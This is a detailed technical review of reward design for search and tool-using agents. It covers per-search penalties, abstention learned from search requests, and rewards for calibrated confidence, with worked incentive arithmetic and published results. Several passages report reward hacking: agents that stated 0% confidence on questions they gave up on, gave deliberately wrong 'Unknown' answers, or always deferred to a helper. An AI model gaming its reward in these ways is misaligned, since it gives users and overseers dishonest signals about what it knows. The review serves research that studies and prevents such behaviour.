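The last row is the most relevant to the dispute. With neither addition, the model earned points only for correct answers and formatting, yet it still zoomed in during 98% of attempts and usually described its crops correctly. A model therefore does not always need a tool bonus to keep using its tools. The starting examples mattered a great deal. Without them, the otherwise full method produced a model that reported seeing the object in 96.3% of the crops that lacked it, so DeepEyes' bonus may not be the cause of its false reports.

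Without question selection, the bonus for direct answers almost eliminated zooming and lowered accuracy on large images. With selection, it reduced zooming by about 11 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.5 points. The final model still benefited from the tool, scoring 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K with it and 71.5% without. These results favour choosing questions that need the tool over rewarding its use on every question.

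Another option is to teach the model to use tools first and then stop rewarding tool use. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) first reward a model for operating its tools correctly, for example by zooming in on a labelled region. In a second stage they reward only the answer and its format, and the model typically calls tools more often as that stage goes on. When they combined the tool and answer rewards in a single stage, the model often went back to reasoning in text alone.

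But rewarding the right crop doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Zhao and colleagues tested CodeV, an earlier model whose training explicitly rewarded zooming in on the target. CodeV reported that the object was missing in 87.9% of the cases where the crop contained it.

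## Charging for each search

A bonus for tool use can teach an agent to look up what it already knows. A penalty for each search can instead discourage it from searching when it needs to. Designers use the penalty because searches take time and money, and because an agent that searches less also reads fewer misleading pages. Some also hope the penalty will make the agent search only when it needs help, so that its searches show what it doesn't know.

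### Scaling the reward by the number of calls

In *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls with the number of tool calls. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of the number of calls. When they instead added a separate reward for making few calls, the model increased its total reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

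In the GRPO version of their method, OTC, the factor depends on m, the number of calls in the attempt, and n, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at that question so far:

- 1, if m = n
- cos(mπ / (2m + c)), if n = 0 and m is above 0, where c is the maximum number of calls
- sin(mπ / (m + n)), if n is above 0.

The search agents could make up to four calls, which gives these rewards for a correct answer:

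| Searches in this attempt | Some correct attempt needed no search | The best correct attempt needed one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

A single lucky guess is enough to bring n down to 0, after which a correct answer found with one search earns 0.87 instead of 1. If p is the agent's chance of being right from memory and q is its chance after one search, answering from memory then has the higher expected reward when p is above 0.87q. For example, if a search makes the agent 80% reliable, answering from memory has the higher expected reward whenever the agent's chance of being right without searching is above 69%.

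With PPO, Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.04 searches per question on Natural Questions, compared with 3.28 for Search-R1, and its exact-match score was almost the same (44.6% against 44.9%). The 3-billion-parameter agent's score fell more, from 40.3% to 35.5%. For a 7-billion-parameter maths model that could run code, calls on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per problem with no loss of accuracy. On the 2025 problems, it solved one fewer out of 30.

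Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, found that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Natural Questions with OTC's reward searched exactly once on every question. An average of about one search per question therefore doesn't mean that the agent has learned which questions need a search.

### A small reward for searching and being wrong

IKEA, another method from 2025, also pays more for correct answers that took fewer searches, but it treats errors differently. Its agent can make up to three searches, and its reward is:

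- 1 + 0.6 × (1 − searches/3) for a correct answer
- 0 for an error without a search
- 0.05 for an error after at least one search
- −1 for output in the wrong format.

A correct answer therefore earns 1.6 from memory, 1.4 after one search, 1.2 after two and 1 after three. Answering from memory averages 1.6p. Searching once and then answering averages

1.4q + 0.05(1 − q) = 1.35q + 0.05,

so memory is the better choice when p is above 0.84q + 0.03. The table gives this threshold for different numbers of searches.

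| Chance of being right after searching (q) | Memory pays above: one search needed | Two searches | Three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

These thresholds are low for anyone who cares about errors. If three searches would make the agent 95% reliable, it still gets a higher expected reward by answering from memory when it is 61% sure.

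The 0.05 points for a wrong answer after a search can also encourage searches that don't help. If a search leaves p unchanged, searching once raises the expected reward when 1.35p + 0.05 is above 1.6p, that is, when p is below 0.2. A second such search never raises it, because it lowers the reward for a correct answer and adds nothing to the reward for a wrong one. The incentive is tiny on average, but when every attempt at a question fails, GRPO's normalisation removes the effect of the reward's size, so training still strongly favours the failed attempts that included a search.

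IKEA's ablation suggests that most of the searches encouraged by the 0.05-point reward are useful. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset that the 3-billion-parameter model had sometimes answered correctly from memory, removing the reward cut searches from 1.00 to 0.48 per question and lowered exact match from 72.5% to 66.0%. But the reward also made the agent less selective. With it, the agent averaged between 1.00 and 1.21 searches per question on every test set, whether the questions were easy or hard for it.

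In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained IKEA on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as a baseline. They set the maximum bonus at 0.2 instead of 0.6. With that maximum, a hollow search raises the expected reward up to p = 0.43. With IKEA's original training settings, the agent skipped the search on only 8% of the questions it could answer from memory. Lin and colleagues judged this agent undertrained and used their own settings for the main comparison.

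They also tested a flat penalty for each search. A correct answer earns 1 minus 0.05 per search, and a wrong answer earns 0. The first three columns below are averages over seven question sets. The last column comes from a separate set of unanswerable questions, for which Lin and colleagues count searching as the right decision.

| Agent | Exact match (%) | Searches per question | Right when it didn't search (%) | Searched on unanswerable questions (%) |
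|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | 1.64 | Almost always searched | 98.5 |
| Flat charge | 33.2 | 0.77 | 36.1 | 43.3 |
| IKEA | 35.3 | 0.88 | 45.0 | 97.0 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 1.08 | 45.1 | 100.0 |

Under the flat charge, a search increases the expected reward if it raises the agent's chance of being right by a little over five percentage points. Yet the agent often skipped searches when its memory was poor. It was wrong on almost two thirds of the questions it answered without searching, and relied on memory for more than half of the unanswerable questions. Raising the charge from 0.05 to 0.25 reduced searches only from 0.77 to 0.67 per question. GRPO's normalisation probably explains both results, because it removes the effect of the charge's size when every attempt is correct.

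IKEA may have done so much better on the unanswerable questions because it gives some reward for wrong answers that follow a search. When every attempt at a training question fails, the flat charge gives them all 0 and the agent learns nothing from them, whereas IKEA still gives a higher reward to the attempts that searched. But the test on unanswerable questions measures only whether the agent searches, so an agent that searched, found nothing and made up an answer would pass.

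AdaSearch does not penalise search calls. It first trains one model to answer both with and without search. It then labels each question by whether the model answers it correctly from memory at least half the time, and rewards the model for predicting that label before it starts answering. The resulting agent was better at deciding when to search, though more than half of its answers from memory were still wrong.

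### Reading a search as "I don't know"

If an agent loses reward for each search and searches anyway, it presumably has low confidence in its memory. Gul and colleagues use this to make a model abstain without training it to say "I don't know". Their method, MASH, trains an agent with a penalty for each search and then removes the search engine. If the agent then tries to search, the program stops it and records an abstention.

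They tried three charges, all of which apply only to correct answers. Each compares an attempt with the correct attempt in its group that used the fewest searches. The agents could search up to five times, which gives these rewards:

| Charge | One search, when another attempt needed none | Two searches, when another needed none | Two searches, when one was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTC | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
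| Exponential, Natural Questions | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Exponential, multi-hop sets | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| OTC-Strict | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

Under OTC-Strict, if the agent guesses correctly from memory in one attempt, all the attempts in the group where it looked the answer up earn the same reward as a wrong answer.

Training has two steps. The first is a cold start, which uses example attempts that a 32-billion-parameter model writes for 1,000 questions. For each question, the program randomly picks zero, one or two searches, forces the larger model to make that many, and keeps a correct attempt if any of five succeeds. About 35% of the examples end in a wrong answer, which is acceptable because they are only meant to make the smaller model try different numbers of searches. The smaller model learns when to search in the second step, reinforcement learning with GRPO.

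Gul and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of three question sets. The table shows accuracy, as judged by a language model, with searches per question in brackets.

| Agent, with search available | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 57.3% (1.00) | 56.3% (3.00) | 45.4% (3.00) |
| OTC, no cold start | 58.9% (1.00) | 44.8% (0.81) | 39.6% (1.57) |
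| MASH, OTC charge | 59.8% (1.00) | 55.4% (1.14) | 46.0% (1.60) |
| MASH, exponential charge | 54.4% (0.65) | 53.8% (1.07) | 44.3% (1.53) |
| MASH, OTC-Strict charge | 56.4% (0.64) | 53.3% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.64) |

The paper's headline gain of 7.6% on multi-hop questions is the average lead, in percentage points, of the OTC-Strict version of MASH over plain OTC. It is not a gain over Search-R1, which was about as accurate as the OTC-Strict version but searched much more. The gain came from the cold start rather than the harsher search penalty, since MASH gained slightly more with OTC's own penalty. Without the cold start, the OTC-Strict agent stopped searching entirely on both multi-hop sets, and its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 10.4%.

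The harsher charges did change the agent's behaviour on Natural Questions. The OTC charge again produced an agent that searched once on almost every question, but with OTC-Strict the agent answered 36% of the questions from memory. It got 57.4% of those right, about the same as the 55.8% it got right after one search.

### How good are the abstentions?

Gul and colleagues then removed the search engine and compared MASH with methods designed for abstention. The strongest was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The preferred response was the right answer for questions the base model could sometimes answer, and "I abstain" for the rest. A weaker method trained the model to imitate similar labels. Unlike MASH, both methods require first measuring what the model knows.

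| Method, without search | Natural Questions: right (%) | Precision (%) | HotpotQA: right (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH, OTC-Strict charge | 20.9 | 57.4 | 17.3 | 59.9 |
| DPO | 22.3 | 56.2 | 19.9 | 53.1 |
| Imitation | 21.7 | 43.3 | 20.7 | 34.2 |
| Examples in the prompt | 23.4 | 42.5 | 14.7 | 31.5 |

MASH performs well, considering that nobody trained it to abstain. On HotpotQA, it scores higher than DPO if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.43 times the reward for a correct answer. However, DPO was better at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. On HotpotQA questions that the base model always got right, MASH abstained 31% of the time and DPO 12%. On those the base model always got wrong, MASH abstained 91% of the time and DPO 86%.

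A request for a search is also an imperfect sign that the agent doesn't know the answer, because whether searching earns more reward than answering depends on how good the search engine is. When the exponential charge halves the reward for one search, and some attempts get the question right from memory, answering from memory earns more on average if p, the chance of being right from memory, is above 0.5q, where q is the chance of being right after a search. If a search would make the agent 60% reliable, the threshold is 0.30. If a search would leave it only 20% reliable, the threshold drops to 0.10, so the agent should guess even when its chance of being right is barely above 10%.

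MASH seems to need a search engine that sometimes fails. Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always returned the right answer. In every run, the agent learned within 50 steps to ask for help on every question, even under the strictest penalty, so asking no longer indicated which answers it didn't know. The best policy would still have been to answer known questions from memory, but always asking worked and was easier to learn. They point out that this setting is equivalent to rewarding abstention directly, with a smaller reward for abstaining than for answering correctly, and the outcome resembles the abstention collapse of agents trained that way.

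MASH can't show whether an agent abstains when a search fails. In the test without search, the attempt ends when the agent asks to search, so it never has to deal with a useless result. With search available, MASH, like Search-R1, gives "I don't know" no more reward than a wrong answer. OTC and SAAS don't reward abstaining after a failed search either, and IKEA gives it the same 0.05 points as a wrong answer.

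### When needed searches disappear

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *SAAS* that penalising every search equally can stop an agent from making searches it needs. They first trained an agent on correctness alone. By step 50 it searched on nearly every question, and eventually about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. When they added a fixed penalty for each search, the number of searches dropped sharply, accuracy fell below that of the first agent, and training collapsed around step 250.

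Lin and colleagues' flat charge made the agent search too little, but didn't make it collapse. Still, a flat charge is the same whether or not the agent already knows the fact it looks up.

SAAS charges only for searches that seem unnecessary. During training the agent makes eight attempts at each question, four of them with search disabled. The results determine the charge:

- If at least two of the four attempts without search are right, every search costs 0.05 points.
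- If none of them is right but an attempt with search is, only searches beyond the fewest in a correct attempt cost 0.05 points each.
- Otherwise, searches are free.

On the fragrance question, two searches were enough to find McComb, so an agent that couldn't answer from memory would be charged only for the third. The charges apply only to fully correct answers and begin once accuracy on a validation set has stopped improving. The program repeats the comparison throughout training, so the charges reflect what the agent can currently answer from memory. This matters because the share of questions it could answer that way rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

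| Average over seven question sets | Accuracy, correctness only → SAAS (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.5 → 45.8 | 2.26 → 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.2 → 48.7 | 2.94 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.6 → 52.8 | 2.21 → 1.25 |

Halving the number of searches is worth losing less than a point of accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model cut searches by two thirds but lost more accuracy, mostly on multi-hop questions. Its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 57.6% to 53.6%, so it probably still skipped some searches it needed.

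Removing either safeguard lowered the 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy. It was 40.9% when Tang and colleagues applied the search penalty from the start of training, and 42.8% when they used the untrained model's knowledge to decide which searches were unnecessary and never updated that decision.

Four attempts are a rough test of knowledge, though. An agent that guesses a question correctly one time in four will get at least two of four attempts right about 26% of the time. SAAS then treats the question as known to the agent and penalises the agent for looking it up.

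### Needing the evidence and using it

SAAS checks whether a search was needed but not whether the answer relied on the results. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rewards the two separately, using small predictors that take the model's internal activations as input. One uses the activations at the end of the prompt to estimate b, the chance that the model would answer correctly without searching. The other uses the activations at the final answer to estimate d, the chance that deleting the retrieved passages would change the answer.

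Cheng and colleagues train both predictors on actual tests. They have the model answer without search, and they delete the passages and let it answer again. After that, the predictors can score attempts without repeating the tests or calling a language-model judge. The reward for a correct answer is

- 1 + αb, if the agent didn't search
- 1 + λd(1 − b), minus a fixed charge η for searching more than once, if it did.

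Errors always earn less than correct answers. With equal weights α and λ and a single search, searching earns more when d(1 − b) is above b. If the answer depends entirely on the passages (d = 1), searching earns more when b is below 0.5. If the answer doesn't depend on them at all (d = 0), the search earns no bonus, so searching before giving a remembered answer never earns more than giving that answer directly.

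A high d doesn't establish that the passages support the answer, because a misleading passage can change an answer too. Deleting the passages also leaves the agent's written reasoning in place, and that reasoning may repeat their content. Cheng and colleagues checked this by deleting the reasoning as well. Both this check and a separate one on how the model generates its answers agreed with the original test in at least 93% of cases.

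On Natural Questions, their 3-billion-parameter agent reached 45.3% exact match with 2.09 searches per question. Search-R1, trained with an added bonus for direct answers, reached 35.2% with 3.28 searches, and SAAS reached 42.8% with 2.12. (Tang and colleagues had measured only 0.72 searches for SAAS on the same question set, so the savings depend heavily on the setup.)

The Search-G1 agent also relied slightly more on its evidence than Search-R1 did. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the fact that gave the answer, 3.4% of the answers Search-G1 had searched for and got right stayed the same, compared with 4.9% for Search-R1. Human annotators found that 36.0% of Search-G1's answers to 600 questions were both correct and supported. An agent trained with GPT-5 as a judge of the evidence scored 35.5%, so Search-G1's main advantage here is that it can be trained without the judge.

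The predictors go out of date quickly. After 150 updates, a predictor that Cheng and colleagues had left unchanged was no better than chance at predicting which questions needed a search, so they refit both predictors every 25 updates.

### Announcing the payoffs instead

A developer who builds a search penalty into training has to retrain the model to change it. The developer can instead state the rewards and penalties in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers. This works only if models act on the stated numbers, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *I-CALM* (2026) found that models' behaviour changed mainly in response to the announced reward for abstaining. But in an experiment published in November 2026, models asked for help even when asking guaranteed them a lower score. Such a model isn't maximising the stated reward, so its requests for help are poor evidence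 of gaps in its knowledge.

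## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

MASH treats a request to search as a sign that the agent doubts its memory. A designer can also have the agent state its confidence directly, such as "70%", with each answer and reward it when those numbers are accurate. Without such training, the numbers are usually far too high, and giving the agent a tool can raise or lower them.

### Search raised confidence, code lowered it

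In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a search engine with a code interpreter as tools for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They tested the model without tools, with a tool but no extra training, and with a tool after reinforcement learning. The search training followed Search-R1, and the code training followed SimpleTIR, a method for maths agents that run Python. The last column below shows the model's average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

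| Question set | Tool | Accuracy: no tool → untrained with tool → trained (%) | Confidence when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5 → 34.3 → 43.1 | 87.9 → 90.1 → 94.8 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7 → 22.4 → 27.4 | 85.9 → 91.1 → 96.7 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2 → 4.4 → 18.2 | 96.8 → 91.5 → 86.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7 → 5.8 → 19.8 | 96.8 → 90.4 → 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4 → 48.6 → 77.0 | 97.1 → 91.3 → 89.0 |

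Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns something, and a useless passage can share enough words with the query to look like support. The agent may also treat searching itself as due diligence. Code feedback is only partial, because code that runs can still contain a logical mistake. The trained code agent was still about 87% confident in its wrong AIME answers.

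The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because the kind of question and the training recipe changed along with the tool. The search questions were all factual and the code questions all mathematical. The model was also almost certain of its wrong maths answers before it had a tool, so its confidence had little room to rise. Training on correctness can itself make a model overconfident, and the experiment had no control trained on the same questions without a tool. But training can't fully explain the results, since confidence moved in the same directions before any training.

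A better test would keep the questions fixed and change the feedback, for example by hiding the error messages or reporting that a search found nothing. When Chandradevan and colleagues told Search-R1 that its searches had found nothing, it still almost never abstained. They didn't measure its confidence, but negative feedback alone doesn't seem to make this agent cautious.

The effect of search also depends on the subject. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, search consistently helped with questions about macroeconomics and sport, but was often neutral or harmful for politics, science and technology. The paper cites earlier work in which search improved calibration on general questions.

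### Making the honest number pay best

In a weather journal in 1950, Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 70% confidence therefore receives a penalty of 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong.

An agent rewarded only on this score has no reason to answer correctly, because a nonsense answer given with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the score alone in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets.

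Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract the Brier score from a reward for correctness. Under their method, RLCR, an answer with confidence q earns

- 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right
- −q² if it is wrong.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the agent earns the most on average by stating its confidence honestly. Its average reward is then p², which gives it a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.4, an honest agent averages 0.16 points, while one that claims to be certain averages −0.20.

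Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. The model received eight paragraphs with each question instead of searching for information. The researchers varied whether these included both, one or neither of the two relevant paragraphs. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in the answer.

The table reports calibration error and discrimination (AUROC). Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, so 0 is perfect. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

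| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Discrimination | Six other sets: accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that predicts confidence | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

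RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one point. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The RLCR model was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions. When it gave contradictory answers in different attempts, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

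### The tie at zero confidence

Xuan and colleagues object that an answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under RLCR whether it is right or wrong. They worry that an agent will settle for wrong answers and report 0% confidence in them.

A tie weakens the incentive to improve, though it does not make a wrong answer more rewarding. At confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more points than a wrong one, which is 1.8 points at 90% confidence and 0.1 at 5%. An honest attempt still earns p² on average, which is above 0 whenever the agent has any chance of being right.

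Giving the Brier score more weight can turn the weak incentive to answer correctly into an incentive to answer wrongly. If the reward is one point for a correct answer minus twice the Brier score, an agent that honestly reports its probability p of being correct averages p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the agent does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero. The logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors without limit, has the same effect when p is below about 0.65 and the designer adds one point for correctness.

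Tan and colleagues observed this in training. On the hard questions in their altered version of HotpotQA, accuracy was 21.0% with a correctness-only reward, 9.6% with the doubled Brier score and 2.0% with the logarithmic score. Agents sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. With RLCR, accuracy on the same questions was 20.3%, so the tie did little harm there.

### The margin-separated reward

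Xuan and colleagues tried two ways of keeping right answers ahead. The simpler one subtracts only a third of the Brier score. A right answer then earns at least 2/3 of a point and a wrong one at most 0, and the honest number is still the best one to state. The other is their margin-separated reward:

- 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] for a right answer
- −β₂q² for a wrong one.

A right answer always earns at least 1, even with 0% confidence. The two positive weights, β₁ and β₂, control how much confidence matters in each case. The expected reward is

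p + β₁p(2q − q²) − β₂(1 − p)q².

To find the most profitable confidence, set the derivative with respect to q to zero:

2β₁p(1 − q) − 2β₂(1 − p)q = 0,

which gives

q = β₁p / [β₁p + β₂(1 − p)].

This equals p for every p only if β₁ = β₂. Otherwise, the reward multiplies the odds that the agent should state by β₁/β₂.

| True chance of being right | Best number to state if β₁ = β₂ | If β₁ is twice β₂ | If β₁ is half β₂ |
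|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 75% | 75% | 86% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 82% |

Tan and colleagues' general test for such rewards leads to the same condition. The January 2026 version of *The Confidence Dichotomy* requires only that both weights be positive and gives no values for them, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee honest confidence. The hyperparameters are in the conference version's appendices, according to its *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Xuan and colleagues, 2026).

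If the weights are equal, the reward is honest but not really new. With β₁ = β₂ = β, it can be rewritten as

(1 + β) × [correctness − β/(1 + β) × Brier score].

At β = 0.5, this reward is 1.5 times a version of the simpler reward in which the Brier score has a third of its original weight. Equal weights are enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.

*SEVA* (2026), which trains a fact-checking agent, shows a more serious problem with uneven weights. Its calibration term adds 0.15 times the stated confidence when the agent is right and subtracts 0.10 times the confidence when it is wrong. If the agent states confidence q and is right with probability p, the term averages q(0.25p − 0.10), so the agent maximises it by claiming 100% confidence whenever p is above 0.4 and 0% whenever p is below. The weights penalise overconfident errors less than they reward confident successes, although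 the paper justifies them on the grounds that overconfident errors are very harmful. The paper also attributes a small bias towards negative verdicts to this term.

A designer can penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence and still make honesty the best policy. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards does this by giving an agent that states confidence q a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. When the agent's true chance of being right, p, is 0.5, claiming 90% lowers its average reward by 0.40, while claiming 10% lowers it by only 0.11. This reward reduced accuracy by at most about 2.5 percentage points on three of their datasets. On the fourth, a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy on the easiest group fell from 53% to 33%.

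### How the trained search agents did

In their main experiment, Xuan and colleagues trained three models, with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters, to search Wikipedia and state how confident they were in their answers. They tested the models on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions not used in training. The table shows averages across the nine combinations of model and question set.

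| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 44.0 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Search-R1 with temperature scaling | 44.0 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| MASH | 42.3 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLCR reward | 33.8 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| A third of the Brier score | 44.3 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.7 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

The margin-separated reward beat the reward with a third of the Brier score on all three measures in all nine combinations, though usually by a small amount. Both rewards beat MASH on average calibration error and discrimination, which suggests that penalising searches doesn't teach an agent to give accurate confidence scores for its answers.

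Temperature scaling is a fairly weak baseline. It softens all confidences by the same factor, so it can't change which answers rank highest. Developers normally fit the factor to data, but Xuan and colleagues fixed it at 1.5. Dividing the log-odds of a stated 95% by 1.5 gives 88%, which is still far too high for an agent that is right less than half the time. The second model in Damani and colleagues' experiment was a much stronger baseline.

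The RLCR agents scored very well on calibration but poorly on accuracy. On SimpleQA Verified, the 3-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.027 but answered only 21.2% of questions correctly, against 34.8% for Search-R1. Its Brier score was also 0.027, and the two measures are equal when an agent only ever states 0% or 100% confidence. If the model did this, its scores imply that it gave 0% to about three quarters of its answers, nearly all of them wrong, and 100% to the rest, of which almost nine in ten were right. Much of its low calibration error would then come from giving up on most questions and stating 0% confidence.

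Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to the tie at zero. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may contribute as much. Suppose the agent gets a question right one time in five, so its accurate confidence is 20%. In about a third of groups of five, every attempt is wrong and the rewards differ only because of confidence. An attempt at 10% earns −0.01 and one at 20% earns −0.04, and the division turns this small difference into a strong push towards 10%. In a group with a right answer, the reward gap between right and wrong answers far outweighs any difference due to confidence. Groups with only wrong answers can therefore drive confidence down to 0%, where a right answer earns no more than a wrong one, and groups with only right answers can drive it up to 100% on easier questions.

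Tan and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with the RLCR reward but without this division, and the model kept its accuracy. But they gave the model the passages instead of letting it search, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models whose initial confidences are close together explore too few other values during reinforcement learning. It proposes first training the model on a wider range of confidences, based on how often its own attempts succeed.

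The margin-separated agents probably also gave extreme confidence scores. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error and Brier score were both 0.303. By the same arithmetic, it gave 100% to about half its answers, of which only about 65% were right, and 0% to the rest, of which a quarter were right. The scores are useful for flagging answers that may be wrong, but they can't be read as probabilities.

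### Live web search and mathematics

Xuan and colleagues then tested the trained agents with live web search, again on SimpleQA Verified. The arrows point from Search-R1 to the agent trained with the margin-separated reward.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2 → 76.2 | 0.213 → 0.175 | 0.659 → 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3 → 71.0 | 0.204 → 0.176 | 0.831 → 0.790 |
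| Qwen3-4B | 85.3 → 85.0 | 0.140 → 0.034 | 0.825 → 0.765 |

Calibration error fell for all three models, meaning their stated confidence came closer to their accuracy overall. But discrimination also fell for two of them, meaning their confidence became less useful for telling wrong answers from right ones. Both can happen because an agent that is right 85% of the time can achieve a calibration error of 0 by saying 85% every time, even though this doesn't show which answers are wrong.

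The results also complicate the idea that noisy search results cause overconfidence, since what the search engine can find may matter more than how noisy it is. The 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent had a calibration error of 0.610 with the old copy of Wikipedia and 0.213 with the supposedly noisier web. Its accuracy was also higher with the web, at 76.2% compared with 34.8%, so its high confidence was justified much more often.

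Xuan and colleagues applied the reward to a 3-billion-parameter agent that used a code interpreter for mathematics. Accuracy changed little or rose slightly. Calibration error fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024, where the agent solved about a fifth of the problems. Before this training, its error on AIME 2024 was higher than the same model's error with search on Natural Questions (0.528). Using a code interpreter may lower an agent's confidence compared with having no tool, but it doesn't make the agent calibrated on problems it can't solve.

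### What a number adds to "I don't know"

When an agent abstains, the user learns only that its confidence was below a threshold the developer chose. If the agent instead gives an answer and states its confidence, each user can decide whether that confidence is high enough. Someone doing a pub quiz can use an answer given with 40% confidence, but a doctor should ignore it. Even a doubtful answer may be a lead worth checking.

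The two approaches are closely related mathematically. Imagine that the agent takes Kalai and colleagues' test, with its penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error, at every threshold t. Stating a confidence of q commits it to answering whenever t is below q and abstaining, for 0 points, otherwise. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the results, with any positive weights, gives a reward for which honesty is best. If the test at threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the totals are

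- right: the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to q, which is 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong: minus the integral of 2t from 0 to q, which is −q².

These are exactly the RLCR rewards, so RLCR in effect trains the agent for every threshold at once. An agent that states only 0% or 100% loses this advantage, because the user learns no more from its number than from an abstention.

Stated confidence can also help a program choose between answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its confidence. This method was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote.

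They are a less reliable guide to whether a long task is going well. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through such tasks were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still much too high.

A confidence reward doesn't encourage the agent to abstain either. If the grader counts "I don't know" as wrong, that answer gets a reward of at most 0 under RLCR, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.01 on average if the agent honestly states 10% confidence. To maximise its reward, the agent should therefore always guess and state a low confidence. That is honest as long as the user sees the number and takes it seriously. Tan and colleagues leave open whether an agent without the necessary information should say so with 100% confidence or speculate with a confidence near 0%.

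### Does an accurate number show that the answer rests on evidence?

A reward for accurate confidence depends only on the answer and the stated number. An agent that remembers Britney Spears's birthplace with 95% reliability should say 95%, and so should one that looked it up in a source that is right 95% of the time, so the user can't tell from a high number where the answer came from. An agent choosing blindly among ten towns should say 10%. The reward makes that agent disclose that it is probably wrong, which is better than a lucky guess stated with confidence.

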